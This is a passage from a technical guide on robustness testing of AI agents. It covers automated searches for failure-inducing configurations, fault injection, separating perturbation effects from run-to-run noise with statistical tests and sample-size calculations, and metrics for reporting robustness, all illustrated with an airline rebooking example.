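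## Automated search for conditions that make an agent fail

In most of the tests described so far, people picked the changes in advance or drew them at random. A program can also choose each change based on the results of earlier runs.

### The search problem

Suppose the airline tester has 10 wordings of Ana Sousa's request, 8 tool conditions (no fault and seven faults), 6 date formats, 5 database sizes and 4 orders for the flight list. Each combination is a configuration, and there are 10 × 8 × 6 × 5 × 4 = 9,600 of them. A search needs four things:

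- a space of configurations, here the 9,600 combinations
- a score that says how close a run came to failure
- a rule for choosing the next configuration from the results so far
- a budget, say 200 runs.

Pass or fail makes a poor score because it doesn't guide the search until a run fails. The tester could instead read the log and give 0 to a run that moves K7Q2 straight to 5 June, 1 to a run that first searches for flights on the wrong date, 2 to a run that books the wrong date and then repairs it, and 3 to a run that leaves a wrong record. The search can then make further changes to configurations that scored 1 or 2. A badly chosen score will mislead the search. For example, if the score were the number of tool calls, an agent that reads every reservation back would look close to failure.

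### Random sampling and combinations

Random sampling is the simplest way to choose which configurations to test, and it is hard to beat. *IBIR* (2020), a paper on injecting bugs into ordinary software, calls simple random sampling one of the most effective techniques for choosing faults. A random sample also gives an estimate of the average failure rate across all possible configurations, which more sophisticated methods don't.

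The tester can also make sure that every pair of settings occurs together at least once. This takes at least 80 runs here, because there are 10 × 8 pairs of a wording and a tool condition and each run covers only one. Covering every triple takes at least 480. According to the lecture slides *Programming Distributed Systems* (Bieniusa, 2019), most failures in distributed systems need no more than three input events, and most of those failures are deterministic. Small combinations are therefore a sensible target if agents fail in similar ways, but an agent's failures may not be deterministic. If a pair of settings makes an agent fail in 30% of runs, a test that tries the pair once will miss the problem 70% of the time.

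### Feedback and language models

Fuzzing starts from a working test, makes small changes to it, keeps the changed tests that make the program do something new, and changes those again. *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents U-Fuzz, a fuzzer for agents with long-term memory, which store facts from earlier conversations and retrieve them later. U-Fuzz looks for cases where the stored facts are right but the agent uses them wrongly. For example, a user might say in March that she prefers an aisle seat and in May that she now prefers a window. If the agent retrieves the March record in June, it will book the wrong seat.

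Each U-Fuzz test consists of a saved memory and a question, and the fuzzer changes one of them at a time. It can reword the question, ask about a different stored fact, or ask about something the memory doesn't contain. It can also update a fact, delete it, or alter an unrelated one. The expected result follows from the change, as in a metamorphic relation. U-Fuzz keeps a variant for further changes if it makes the agent retrieve a record that no earlier test retrieved, or a new combination of records. This choice doesn't depend on whether the variant failed, so the checker's mistakes can't affect which variants are kept.

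Meng and colleagues compared U-Fuzz with four other rules on LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations. Each rule had 8,000 runs on each of four memory systems. The table gives the number of distinct failures, averaged over three repetitions.

| Rule | Mem0 | A-Mem | Graphiti | MemOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 12.7 | 21.7 | 18.7 | 15.0 |
| A language model writes and selects the changes | 22.0 | 29.7 | 27.3 | 26.0 |
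| A language model predicts which variants will fail | 23.3 | 35.7 | 23.3 | 25.3 |
| Feedback on newly reached records only | 27.7 | 31.3 | 30.3 | 30.0 |
| U-Fuzz | 45.3 | 73.3 | 62.0 | 53.7 |

U-Fuzz found more than three times as many failures as random changes on every system. The rule that only sought new records reached almost as many of them as U-Fuzz did (59% against 62% on Mem0), so reaching more of the memory doesn't explain U-Fuzz's lead. The language models beat random changes, but their predictions beat simple feedback only on A-Mem. Some of these failures would never reach a user, because after an update U-Fuzz counts a failure whenever the old record ranks above the new one, even if the agent gives the right answer.

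A language model can write invalid or unrealistic tests here, as it can when it edits benchmark tasks. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026), a study of faults in cloud software, notes that a generated fault can also be equivalent to no change.

### Searching for the limits of a policy

*AdaT²* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a tester that sees only the conversation to search for boundaries, the points at which a policy requires an agent to behave differently. In the airline tasks of τ³-bench, a newer member of the τ-bench family, all flights in a reservation must have the same cabin class. The agent may therefore move both of a customer's flights to economy but must refuse to move only one.

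A language model first holds 24 exploratory conversations with the agent and extracts rules from its replies. AdaT² then combines a rule with one of 91 instructions for changing a test, such as "omit one required input", and a model writes the resulting test. In one experiment there were 126 rules, which gives 11,466 combinations, and the budget allowed 400 attempts. The search picks the rule least similar to those it has already used, and then the instruction *k* with the highest value of

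f(*k*) = q(θ_k) · q(μ_k) · γ^(m_k)

Here θ_k is the probability that the instruction produces a usable test, and μ_k is the expected reward from that test. The function q takes an optimistic estimate of each from the results so far, so the search still tries instructions it has rarely used. The last factor halves the score each time the search uses the instruction (γ = 0.5, and m_k counts the earlier attempts).

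The reward is highest when the agent passes and zero when it fails. Lin and colleagues chose this reward because failures often come from flawed tests, but it steers the search away from instructions that expose faults.

To write 50 tests, AdaT² needed about 52 attempts for the airline and 53 for the shop, while random selection needed about 75 and 71. A version that never learned from its results needed about 55 and 52, so most of the reduction in attempts came from the initial ranking of the instructions rather than feedback. The agent failed about as many valid tests under random selection as under AdaT².

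AdaT² wrote 1,176 tests across four domains, and a human expert confirmed an agent fault in 12 runs. Lin and colleagues also planted eight faults in the airline agent and eight in the shop agent by rewriting the agents' policies. AdaT² caught all eight airline faults and four of the shop faults, while AgentEval, an earlier method, caught five and two. AdaT² had more than three times as many tests, which probably explains part of its lead.

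### Impossible tasks among the failures

A search for failures will also find impossible tasks, since every agent fails them. AIProbe therefore gives each configuration to a planner as well as to the agent, to check whether the task can be solved. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) tests AIProbe on simulated agents that fly aircraft, play games or cross a grid, none of which used a language model.

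AIProbe generates 10,000 configurations by Latin hypercube sampling, which divides the range of every parameter into equal bins and samples from each bin. A planner then tries actions in the simulator, without using the agent's own model of the world, to find a sequence that completes each task. Finally, the agent attempts the tasks. AIProbe attributes a failure to the agent if the planner found a way to complete the task, and to the configuration if no plan exists.

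In the grid, the agent has to reach a goal without stepping in lava. On average, about 6,815 of the 10,000 configurations were impossible, and the unmodified agent completed all the others. Without a planner to identify the impossible configurations, a tester would have reported a 68% failure rate for an agent that made no mistakes.

Mehta and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to write 10,000 configurations that would probably make the agent fail. The table gives the failures of the unmodified agents.

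| Simulation | GPT-4o's configurations | AIProbe's configurations | Wider coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 4,890 | 483 | AIProbe |
| Cooperative navigation | 137 | 139 | Equal |
| Two-legged walking robot | 8,101 | 7,880 | AIProbe |
| Flappy Bird | 7,885 | 1,238 | AIProbe |
| Lava grid | 8,793 | 6,815 | GPT-4o |

GPT-4o's configurations triggered more failures in four of the five simulations, usually from a narrower part of the space. But these counts include impossible tasks, which Mehta and colleagues don't separate out for GPT-4o. The lava agent had no failures on solvable tasks, which suggests that many of GPT-4o's 8,793 failures in that simulation came from impossible grids. The Flappy Bird figures may not be comparable either, because elsewhere the paper gives AIProbe's total for the same agent as 7,992, slightly more than GPT-4o's.

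AIProbe's planner needs a simulator without randomness, so it couldn't determine whether the walking robot's tasks were possible. On Flappy Bird it ran out of time on 7,711 of 10,000 configurations. It is also hard to confirm that the tasks it labels impossible really are. It labelled 817 Flappy Bird tasks impossible, but an exhaustive search with the same time limit proved only 20 impossible.

An airline's database is easier to search than a flight simulator, so a program could try every short sequence of tool calls on a copy of the database and check whether any puts K7Q2 on 5 June.

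### Working backwards from a success

Searching for faults that cause failure can take many runs because faults can occur together. *Lineage-driven Fault Injection* (Alvaro, Rosen and Hellerstein, 2015) proposes a way to choose which faults to inject. The tester starts from a successful run and identifies the data and services that the success depended on, called its lineage. Only faults in those places could have prevented the success. *Feedback-based, Automated Failure Testing of Microservice-based Applications* (2019) describes the procedure as a loop. A program writes the possible ways to prevent success as a logical formula, solves it, injects one of the solutions and updates the formula with the result.

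In the airline example, a successful run depends on `get_reservation`, `search_flights` and `change_reservation`. Let G, S and C stand for permanent faults in these tools. Any one of them would break this run:

G ∨ S ∨ C

The tester injects C. The agent responds by cancelling K7Q2 and booking a new seat on 5 June, which the test designers have agreed to accept. There are now two routes to success, so a set of faults has to break both. With K for a fault in `cancel_reservation` and B for one in `book_reservation`, the formula becomes:

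(G ∨ S ∨ C) ∧ (G ∨ S ∨ K ∨ B)

Apart from G and S alone, its smallest solutions are C with K and C with B. C with B is the dangerous one, because the agent fails to change the date, cancels the reservation, and then can't book another seat, so Ana Sousa loses her flight. A fault in `book_reservation` alone would have no effect, because the agent normally never calls it. *ProFIPy* (2020), a tool for ordinary software, uses a simpler method. It runs the program once without faults, then injects faults only at the points that run reached, so it would never have tried B.

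At Netflix, the method made a very large search space manageable. Starting the app involved about 100 services, so there were 2^100 possible combinations of failures. According to the slides for Alvaro and Andrus's talk *Monkeys in Lab Coats II*, 200 experiments found 11 critical bugs. An earlier version of the slides gave six.

The choice of faults transfers to agents quite well, because their logs record every tool call. Iannillo and colleagues offer a reason to use those logs. In their fault condition, 55 runs met no fault, and 29 of these made no tool calls, so a random injector could never have affected them. Among runs that had at least one fault, having more made no clear difference to the score.

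Two parts of the method transfer badly to agents. First, a log shows what the model received but not what it used. The tester can trace some values, such as a flight number that appears in the reply to `search_flights` and again in the call to `change_reservation`, but can't see whether a sentence in the airline's rules influenced the decision. Second, agents vary between runs. The goal in the original paper, as quoted in MaisonBisson's *Improving automated fault injection*, is a guarantee that no bug remains, for a given input and bound, once the search finds nothing. But an agent that succeeded today by cancelling and rebooking may not try that tomorrow, so one success doesn't rule out a solution of the formula.

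### Failures that happen by chance

Variation between runs also makes a search report false weaknesses. Suppose the airline agent fails 10% of its runs in every configuration. If the tester tries 200 configurations once each, about 20 will fail, even though none of them is worse than the rest. A search guided by failures would then waste its remaining runs on variations of those 20.

The tester can filter out false entries by rerunning each failing configuration from a freshly restored state and ignoring the run that found it. Suppose the tester reruns each of the 20 configurations five times and accepts a weakness only if at least three of the five runs fail. This takes 100 extra runs. An ordinary configuration, with its 10% failure rate, passes this test 0.9% of the time, so the tester should expect about 0.2 false entries instead of 20. The same test confirms a configuration with a true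 failure rate of 80% in 94% of cases.

Moderate weaknesses are harder to confirm. A configuration that fails 30% of the time, three times the normal rate, meets the standard for confirmation in only 16% of cases. Finding these weaknesses takes more runs per configuration, and the tester should decide how many before looking at the results.

### Reducing a failure

A test case that produces a confirmed failure usually includes changes that did not contribute to it. The tester can remove the changes one at a time, restoring a change only if the agent stops failing without it, a procedure called delta debugging. Each step needs repeated runs, because an agent may succeed by chance after an irrelevant change is removed, which would make that change look essential.

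Suppose the search found a configuration with five changes. Ana Sousa rewords her request and mentions her sister's wedding, the database contains a hundred extra reservations, dates appear as "05 Jun 2026", and the flight list is no longer in date order. With invented numbers, the reduction might go like this:

| Changes that remain | Failures in 20 fresh runs |
|---|---|
| All five | 16 |
| All except the rewording | 17 |
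| Also without the wedding | 15 |
| Also without the extra reservations | 16 |
| Only the date format | 3 |
| Only the list order | 2 |

The agent fails only when the new date format and the new list order are combined. This is a much better bug report than the original configuration, and it suggests that the agent uses an entry's position when it has trouble reading the date. Each reduced version also needs the usual validity check, because removing a change can break a task as easily as adding one.

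### Testing an explanation in new tasks

To find out whether an agent makes the same mistake on other tasks, *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) turns each failure into a hypothesis and writes new tasks to test it. When an agent fails, a language model reads the log and records what the agent did wrong, at what point, under what condition, and what it should have done. For example, it might record that the agent calculated a total but stopped without saving the report, in a task that required a file.

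ProbeAgent then builds "sibling" tasks that keep the suspected condition and change the rest, such as the subject, the data or the file format. The same agent attempts each sibling, normally three times, and another model judges whether the same error recurs. When there are three or more siblings, an error that recurs in at least two-thirds of them counts as "agent behaviour", and one that recurs in none counts as specific to the original task.

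Huang and colleagues ran this on 22 combinations of model and scaffold, starting from 14 tasks in ten benchmarks, and collected 1,244 explained failures. Sibling testing covers a small part of them. Of 239 explanations in one analysis, 119 reached the test:

| Result | Explanations |
|---|---|
| Recurred in no sibling | 48 |
| Recurred in some, but fewer than two-thirds | 26 |
| Met the standard for agent behaviour | 20 |
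| Fewer than three siblings tested | 25 |

Only about a fifth of the explanations with enough siblings met the standard, which is a good reason not to trust a plausible explanation of a single log. The standard is also lenient, because a sibling counts if the error recurs in just one of three attempts. If an agent makes a particular error in 10% of its runs on any task, whatever the condition, the error will appear at least once in three attempts 27% of the time, and in at least two of three siblings 18% of the time. Chance recurrences could therefore account for many of the 20. ProbeAgent also has no siblings that leave out the suspected condition, so recurrence shows that an agent repeats a mistake but not that the condition triggers it.

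Over 1,451 rounds of task construction, automatic checks rejected 349 candidates, and a reviewing model rejected another 638 that had passed them. The problem it flagged most often was a checker that rewarded a shortcut. Huang and colleagues examined 20 of the environments by hand and found that six still had a wrong expected answer or an ambiguous output format.

### The worst case and the average

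An agent's average failure rate depends on how often each configuration occurs:

average failure rate = Σ w(*x*) · p(*x*)

where w(*x*) is the share of real requests that arrive in configuration *x*, and p(*x*) is the agent's failure rate there. A search looks for a large p(*x*) and ignores w(*x*). If the date format and list order from the example make the agent fail 80% of the time where it would normally fail 10%, but occur together in one request in a thousand, they add only 0.07 percentage points to the average.

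The share of failures among the configurations tried is no better as an estimate, because it depends on the search. In the aircraft simulation, the agent failed on 49% of GPT-4o's configurations and on fewer than 5% of AIProbe's. Failure counts also depend on the search. ProbeAgent found 35 groups of failures for GLM-5 and six for its successor, GLM-5.2, but when both models attempted the same five environments, the difference in their failure rates was not statistically significant (p = 0.45).

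The worst failure rate found in a search also overestimates the true failure rate of the configuration that produced it. If an agent fails 10% of the time in every configuration and a tester runs all 200 configurations five times each, there is an 82% probability that at least one configuration will fail three or more of its runs. The tester would then report a worst-case failure rate of at least 60%, when the true rate is 10%. Fresh runs of the selected configuration correct this error, but they estimate p(*x*) only for that configuration. To estimate the average failure rate, the airline would have to draw requests and tool conditions at random from its own logs.

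## Separating the effect of a perturbation from run-to-run randomness

Agents vary from run to run, so before attributing a lower score to a perturbation, a tester needs to know how much the score varies when nothing has changed.

### Why identical runs differ

A language model writes one token at a time. It computes a probability for every candidate token, and a setting called temperature controls how randomly the software picks among them. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, but the same prompt can still produce different replies because computers round the results of arithmetic. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and the order depends on the hardware and on how the server groups requests. If two tokens are almost equally probable, this tiny difference can change which one the software picks.

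One different token can change the whole run, because each token the model generates depends on all the earlier ones. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 on a SWE-bench Verified task that asked for a new method in one of Django's classes. The runs were identical for 93 tokens. Then the agent planned to search for the class in one run and to look through the source code in the other. In the first run, it searched a single file and later inserted the method in the wrong place, which broke the syntax. In the second, it searched a whole directory and solved the task.

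The agent's environment also varies between runs. *WatchPoint* (Yang, Yang and Liu, 2026) ran coding agents on web development projects at temperature 0 and searched the logs for causes of variation. Sometimes a web server was still starting when the agent sent its first request. Network delays made a step time out in one run but not in another. Directory listings came back in a different order, so the agent edited a different file first.

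Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't remove run-to-run randomness, and it can change what the test measures. In the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0 in the same scaffold. The spread of scores didn't shrink at temperature 0 for any combination of model and scaffold. A robustness test should use the settings the deployed agent will use.

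### How much scores move

Bjarnason and colleagues ran three open models in two scaffolds at two temperatures. Each of the 12 configurations attempted all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times, for 60,000 runs in total. Within each configuration, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviation of the score ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. The researchers write in their abstract that it exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, but this is true of only three of the six configurations at that setting.

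With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two single scores has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or 2.1 points. Two identical agents will score more than 4 points apart about one time in 20. Most robustness tests have far fewer than 500 tasks, and smaller tests give noisier scores. For similar tasks, the standard deviation of a single score would be about 3.4 points with 100 tasks and 6.7 with 25.

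Results on individual tasks are less stable than the average. Yang and colleagues compared the first attempts of two configurations that used the same coding model, and 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) passed in one and failed in the other. One configuration gave the agent extra feedback, but only after a failed first attempt. Conditions for the first attempts still weren't strictly identical, because the tasks in each project build on one another and an agent that fails a task twice never reaches the later ones. Feedback that helped the agent pass one task on its second attempt could therefore let it reach the next. One early failure can also change many later results, so 11.5% may not be typical of independent tasks.

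In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) compared noise with the effect of the agent's configuration. Their agents had to find and run specialised scientific models, for example to estimate the distance of galaxies. They ran each of 432 configurations five times on every task, varying the information in the prompt, the time limit and the language model, among other things. Among runs that made a genuine attempt, about 54% of the variance in scores was between repeated runs of the same configuration. The share rose to about 61% when they included completed runs that scored little better than a trivial answer.

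These shares depend on how much the configurations differ, and here the configurations ranged from no extra information to a full recipe for the task. Most perturbations change much less, so noise probably accounts for a larger share of the variation in a robustness test.

### A hundred tasks and no effect

Suppose an agent succeeds on each of 100 tasks with probability 0.7, and a perturbation has no effect on it. The tester runs every task once clean and once perturbed. The expected results are:

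| | Passes perturbed | Fails perturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Passes clean | 49 | 21 |
| Fails clean | 21 | 9 |

All 21 tasks in the top right are false alarms, but a tester who reads their logs will probably find a plausible cause in many of them, such as the agent hesitating over the new date format.

The two overall scores will rarely be equal either. Their difference has a standard deviation of about 6.5 points, so the perturbed score will be at least 5 points lower about one time in four.

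Selecting tasks by their clean result makes the error worse. If the tester keeps only the 70 or so tasks that the agent passed clean, the clean success rate on them is 100% by construction. The perturbed success rate is still 70%, so a harmless perturbation seems to lower the success rate by 30 points. Testing only tasks the agent can do is reasonable, but the tester then has to rerun them clean and use only the new runs as the baseline.

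### Clean runs as a noise floor

The most direct remedy is to compare clean runs with each other. The difference between them is the noise floor, and a difference has to be clearly larger than that to be attributed to a perturbation.

In an experiment by Yang and colleagues, the share of tasks solved within two attempts rose by 2.7 points on the 28 projects where their feedback system was active. On 20 other projects, where the system was switched off in both configurations, the share fell by 3.2 points. The system could not have caused that drop, so the 2.7-point gain is much weaker evidence for the system than it would seem without those 20 projects.

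Repeating every condition is expensive, so some researchers repeat only the baseline. Hu, Jiang and colleagues tested ways to make coding agents cheaper (*Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, 2026). They ran each of eight baselines three times, measured the spread, and assumed that the modified agents would vary as much as the matching baseline. They also set a stricter threshold for effects measured in a single run. To check the assumption, they repeated nine of the modified conditions, and eight showed no distinguishable increase in noise.

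The assumption is riskier for perturbations. If an agent always passes a clean task, its results don't vary between runs, but they will vary a lot if a perturbation lowers its success rate to 60%. Three runs also give a poor estimate of the spread. If scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation extends from about half to about six times the estimate.

### Pairing by task

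Running both versions of the same task reduces noise by keeping differences in difficulty out of the comparison. Suppose the agent always passes 50 of the 100 tasks and passes each of the other 50 with probability 0.4. Its average is still 70%, but the tester should expect 12 false failures and 12 false improvements instead of 21 of each. The standard deviation of the difference in pass rates falls from 6.5 points to 4.9.

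When each task has one clean and one perturbed run, the tester can use McNemar's test, which looks only at the discordant pairs, the tasks whose two results differ. If the perturbation has no effect on any task, each discordant pair is equally likely to go either way. In a test of 100 tasks with 42 discordant pairs, a split of 26 new failures to 16 improvements has a p-value of 0.16, meaning that a split at least that uneven would occur by chance 16% of the time. The split has to reach 28 to 14 before the p-value drops below 0.05, so this test can't confirm a drop smaller than 14 points.

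With several runs per task, a bootstrap is more convenient. The tester calculates the drop for each task, then draws 100 tasks at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and averages their drops to get one simulated result. After the tester repeats the draw 10,000 times, the middle 95% of the results form a 95% confidence interval.

Each draw has to take whole tasks, with all of their runs and variants. If an agent misreads one airline rule, it may fail all 12 variants of a task that depends on it. Treating those 12 failures as independent evidence would make the interval too narrow. Resampling only the runs within each task instead estimates how much the result would change if somebody repeated the experiment on the same tasks.

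### Comparing many kinds of perturbation

If a tester compares 12 kinds of perturbation with the clean runs at the usual 5% threshold, and none of the perturbations has any effect, the probability of at least one false alarm is 46% (1 − 0.95¹²), assuming the tests are independent. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each p-value must be below 0.05/12, or about 0.004, to count as significant.

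Holm's method gives the same protection and misses fewer real effects. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. A tester choosing perturbations for further study may prefer the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which allows some false alarms but limits their expected share among the reported effects.

### Many variants or many runs

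A tester can often produce many variants of a task, for example by rewording Ana Sousa's request in 20 ways. If only 20 perturbed runs are possible, the tester could run 20 variants once each or four variants five times each. Mahmud and colleagues derive which choice is better for their rewritten repositories, and their argument applies to any randomly generated variants.

Let *p*_V be the probability that the agent succeeds on variant *V*. The tester wants to estimate μ, the average of *p*_V over all the variants that the generator could produce. Two quantities describe the noise:

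- σ² = Var(*p*_V) measures how much the variants differ in difficulty.
- ν = E[*p*_V(1 − *p*_V)] is the average variance of a single run when the variant stays the same.

Suppose the tester draws *N* variants and runs each *K* times. The success rate on one variant has variance σ² + ν/*K*, because repeated runs average out the agent's randomness but can't make the variant more typical. Averaging over *N* independent variants divides this by *N*. With *R* = *NK* runs in total, the variance of the estimate is

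Var(μ̂) = (σ² + ν/*K*)/*N* = σ²/*N* + ν/(*NK*) = (*K*σ² + ν)/*R*

For a fixed *R*, this is smallest at *K* = 1, because a run on a new variant samples both kinds of randomness and a repeated run samples only the agent's. If all the variants are equally difficult, *K* doesn't matter. The estimate is also unbiased when *K* = 1, since a single run already succeeds with probability *p*_V.

For example, suppose the agent succeeds 90% of the time on half of the possible rewordings and 50% of the time on the others. Then μ = 0.7, σ² = 0.04 and ν = 0.17. With 20 runs, the results are:

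| Variants (*N*) | Runs on each (*K*) | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 10.2 points |
| 4 | 5 | 13.6 points |
| 1 | 20 | 22.0 points |

The same reasoning applies to tasks. If the drop differs between tasks and the tester wants the average over all tasks of that kind, each extra pair of runs is most useful on a new task. But benchmarks have a limited number of tasks, so testers end up repeating them.

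A tester needs to run one variant repeatedly when the question is about that variant. To report that the agent fails when dates appear as "05 Jun 2026", the tester has to run that format many times. Some faults also have only one version, such as a permanent refusal from `change_reservation`, so there are no other variants to sample.

Only repeated runs can show whether variants differ in difficulty. If an agent runs once on each of 20 variants and succeeds on 14, it may have a 70% chance of success on every variant, or it may always pass those 14 and always fail the other six. In the second case, the agent has a weakness that a developer could find and fix.

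The best value of *K* also depends on the cost of producing and checking each variant. If that costs as much as *c* runs, the most efficient choice is about √(*c*ν/σ²) runs per variant. In the example, if a person's review of each rewording costs as much as five runs, the formula gives 4.6, so the tester should run each approved rewording about five times.

### How many runs a five-point drop takes

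Suppose the airline wants to detect a drop from 70% to 65%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the drop if it is real. With one clean run and one perturbed run per task, the number of tasks needed is approximately

*M* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *v*/δ²

Here δ is the drop, 0.05, and *v* is the variance of the difference within a pair. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution's values for the 5% risk and the 80% power. For pass-or-fail results, *v* is the probability of a discordant pair minus δ².

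If all tasks are equally difficult, the probability of passing the clean version and failing the perturbed one is 0.7 × 0.35 = 0.245, and the probability of the reverse is 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195. So *v* = 0.44 − 0.0025 = 0.4375, and *M* is about 1,370 tasks, or 2,740 runs. If the agent instead always passes half of the tasks, and its success rate on the other half falls from 40% to 30%, the average drop is the same, but *v* is 0.2275 and *M* is about 715.

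The measurements by Bjarnason and colleagues suggest that the lower figure is realistic for software repair. They calculate the number of complete passes through the benchmark as *n* ≥ 2(2.8 × *s*/Δ)², where *s* is the standard deviation of the score and Δ is the difference to detect. With *s* = 1.5 points and Δ = 5 points, this gives 1.4 passes through 500 tasks, or about 700 runs per condition, which means two full passes in practice. Detecting a difference of 2 points would take nine passes, and 1 point would take 36.

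With only 100 tasks of equal difficulty, the airline would need about 14 clean runs of each task and one run on each of 14 variants of it, or 2,800 runs in total. That is enough to estimate the drop on those 100 tasks, but more runs wouldn't make the tasks more representative of other requests.

Testing 12 kinds of perturbation takes many more runs. With a Bonferroni correction, each condition needs about 24 runs per task, or roughly 31,000 runs in total, even though all the kinds share the same clean runs. The airline can cut this total by about a fifth by giving the clean baseline a larger share of the runs, since its noise affects all 12 comparisons. A standard rule for comparing *k* conditions with one baseline is to give the baseline √*k* times as many runs as each condition. Here that means about 55 clean runs per task and 16 for each kind of perturbation, or 24,700 runs in total.

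If each run cost $1, the airline might reasonably decide that it doesn't need to detect a five-point drop in every category. Detecting a ten-point drop from a single kind of perturbation takes about a quarter as many runs. The airline could also try all 12 kinds with a few runs each, then retest the three that look worst with new runs. It has to set the number of runs in advance, because checking the p-value after every batch and stopping as soon as it falls below 0.05 produces more false alarms.

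### Two published designs

Mahmud and colleagues follow most of this advice. They gave each task 20 clean runs and 20 runs on different variants, each in a fresh environment with the same settings. They chose tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 had already solved, but measured the clean success rate with new runs, so the selection did not create a false drop in success. The selection does limit the results to tasks that a strong model can solve.

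Their confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because the bootstrap never resamples the tasks. Three tasks caused most of the 6.7-point drop in that configuration, and without them the average drop would be only about 2.5 points. The bootstrap also treats each task's observed success rate as exact when it simulates new runs. If an agent passed a task in all 20 runs, it passes in every simulated run too, so the task adds no uncertainty. Yet the researchers' own interval for a single task with 20 passes out of 20 in both conditions extends 16 points on either side.

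They describe no correction for their 16 comparisons. A correction wouldn't overturn the general finding that rewriting does some harm, but it could shorten the list of six configurations with a significant drop. The other ten are not necessarily robust, because the experiment could miss a drop of one or two points. If all the SWE-bench Verified tasks were equally difficult, an experiment of this size could reliably detect a drop of about five points in one configuration. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so it can probably detect somewhat smaller drops.

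Another weakness of the comparison between models is that each model generated the names in its own decoy code, so different models faced different variants. AgentPerturb avoids this problem by saving one set of variants for all models.

AgentPerturb (Xu and colleagues) has a weaker statistical design. It pairs runs by task and uses 12 different variants instead of repeating one. But it computes the clean score from only 25 runs and the perturbed score from 300, so most of the noise comes from the clean score.

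If a model solves 32% of the clean Toolathlon tasks and 24% of the perturbed ones, and the tasks are equally difficult, the standard deviation is 9.3 points for the clean score and 2.5 for the perturbed score. The standard deviation of the drop is 9.6 points, which is more than the 8-point drop itself. Running each clean task four more times would increase the total from 325 runs to 425 and halve the drop's standard deviation to about 4.9 points. If tasks differ in difficulty, all these standard deviations are lower, but the clean runs still contribute most of the noise. The general decline in AgentPerturb's scores is much more credible than any single model's result because it is averaged over ten models.

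Comparing families of perturbation is even harder. Each model has only 25 pairs per family, and perhaps ten of them will be discordant by chance. Those ten would have to split into nine failures and one improvement for McNemar's test to show a significant difference. That is a drop of 32 percentage points, before any correction for testing 12 families.

Keeping only the Toolathlon tasks whose runs all finished within the computing budget may also have biased the result. If a perturbation made an agent loop until the budget ran out, this filter would have excluded the task, so the measured drop in performance may be too small.

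## Measures for reporting robustness alongside accuracy

Testing produces a clean and a perturbed success rate for each agent, and the measure the tester uses to report them can change which agent looks better.

### Drops and ratios

Suppose agent A succeeds on 90% of clean tasks and 72% of perturbed ones, and agent B on 60% and 51%.

| Measure | Formula | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean success rate | *C* | 90% | 60% |
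| Perturbed success rate | *P* | 72% | 51% |
| Absolute drop | *C* − *P* | 18 points | 9 points |
| Relative drop | (*C* − *P*)/*C* | 20% | 15% |
| Success ratio | *P*/*C* | 0.80 | 0.85 |

Agent A looks more fragile by all three comparisons, but it completes far more of the perturbed tasks, so an airline choosing between the two agents should normally take A. The drop is more useful to A's developers, because it measures how many successes they could recover.

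The absolute drop is the number of extra failures per 100 tasks, while the relative drop is the share of the agent's successes that are lost. The success ratio is 1 minus the relative drop, so it adds no information. The absolute and relative drops can rank two agents differently. If A fell only from 90% to 78%, its absolute drop would be larger than B's (12 points against 9), but its relative drop would be smaller (13% against 15%).

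Both the absolute and the relative drop can make a weak agent look robust. An agent that succeeds on 10% of clean tasks can't lose more than 10 points, and one that always fails has an absolute drop of zero and an undefined relative drop. In AgentPerturb, Kimi-K3 had the smallest relative loss on the office tasks, but its perturbed score was below that of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which lost almost half of its clean score.

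*TrustDABench* (2026), a benchmark for data analysis, reports the absolute drop next to a conditional failure rate, which is how often a model fails the perturbed version of a task after solving the clean version. This rate differs from the relative drop because it also counts failures that happen by chance. If all tasks are equally difficult for agent A, it will fail 28% of the perturbed versions of tasks it passed clean, although its relative drop is 20%.

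### Averages, worst cases and repeated runs

A perturbed success rate is usually an average over several kinds of perturbation. Suppose the airline used three kinds equally often:

| Perturbation | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded request | 86% | 52% |
| New date format | 85% | 51% |
| False success message | 45% | 50% |
| Average | 72% | 51% |
| Worst type | 45% | 50% |

Agent A scores higher on average, but B scores higher on the worst type. The breakdown also shows A's developers what to fix, since A rarely checks whether a change has gone through, whereas B's weakness is general.

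The worst case per task is stricter because it counts a task as passed only if the agent passes every variant of it. It therefore can't exceed the success rate on the worst type. For A it could be as high as 45%, if all the failures fall on the same tasks, or as low as 16%, if they overlap as little as possible. The measure also falls as the tester adds variants, even harmless ones, because each gives the agent another chance to fail. Worst-case figures are therefore comparable only between tests with the same number of variants and runs.

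pass^k, the probability that *k* independent runs of the same task all succeed, falls as *k* rises. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an agent that rebooks a flight with probability 0.7. It has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts (pass@3) but only a 34.3% chance of succeeding all three times (pass^3).

For a whole benchmark, pass^k also depends on how the successes are spread over the tasks. If B has a 60% chance of passing each clean task, its pass^3 is 21.6%. If it always passes 60% of the tasks and never passes the others, its pass^3 is 60%. The success rate is 60% in both cases, but the second agent is much easier to deploy safely because the airline can send the tasks it never solves to staff.

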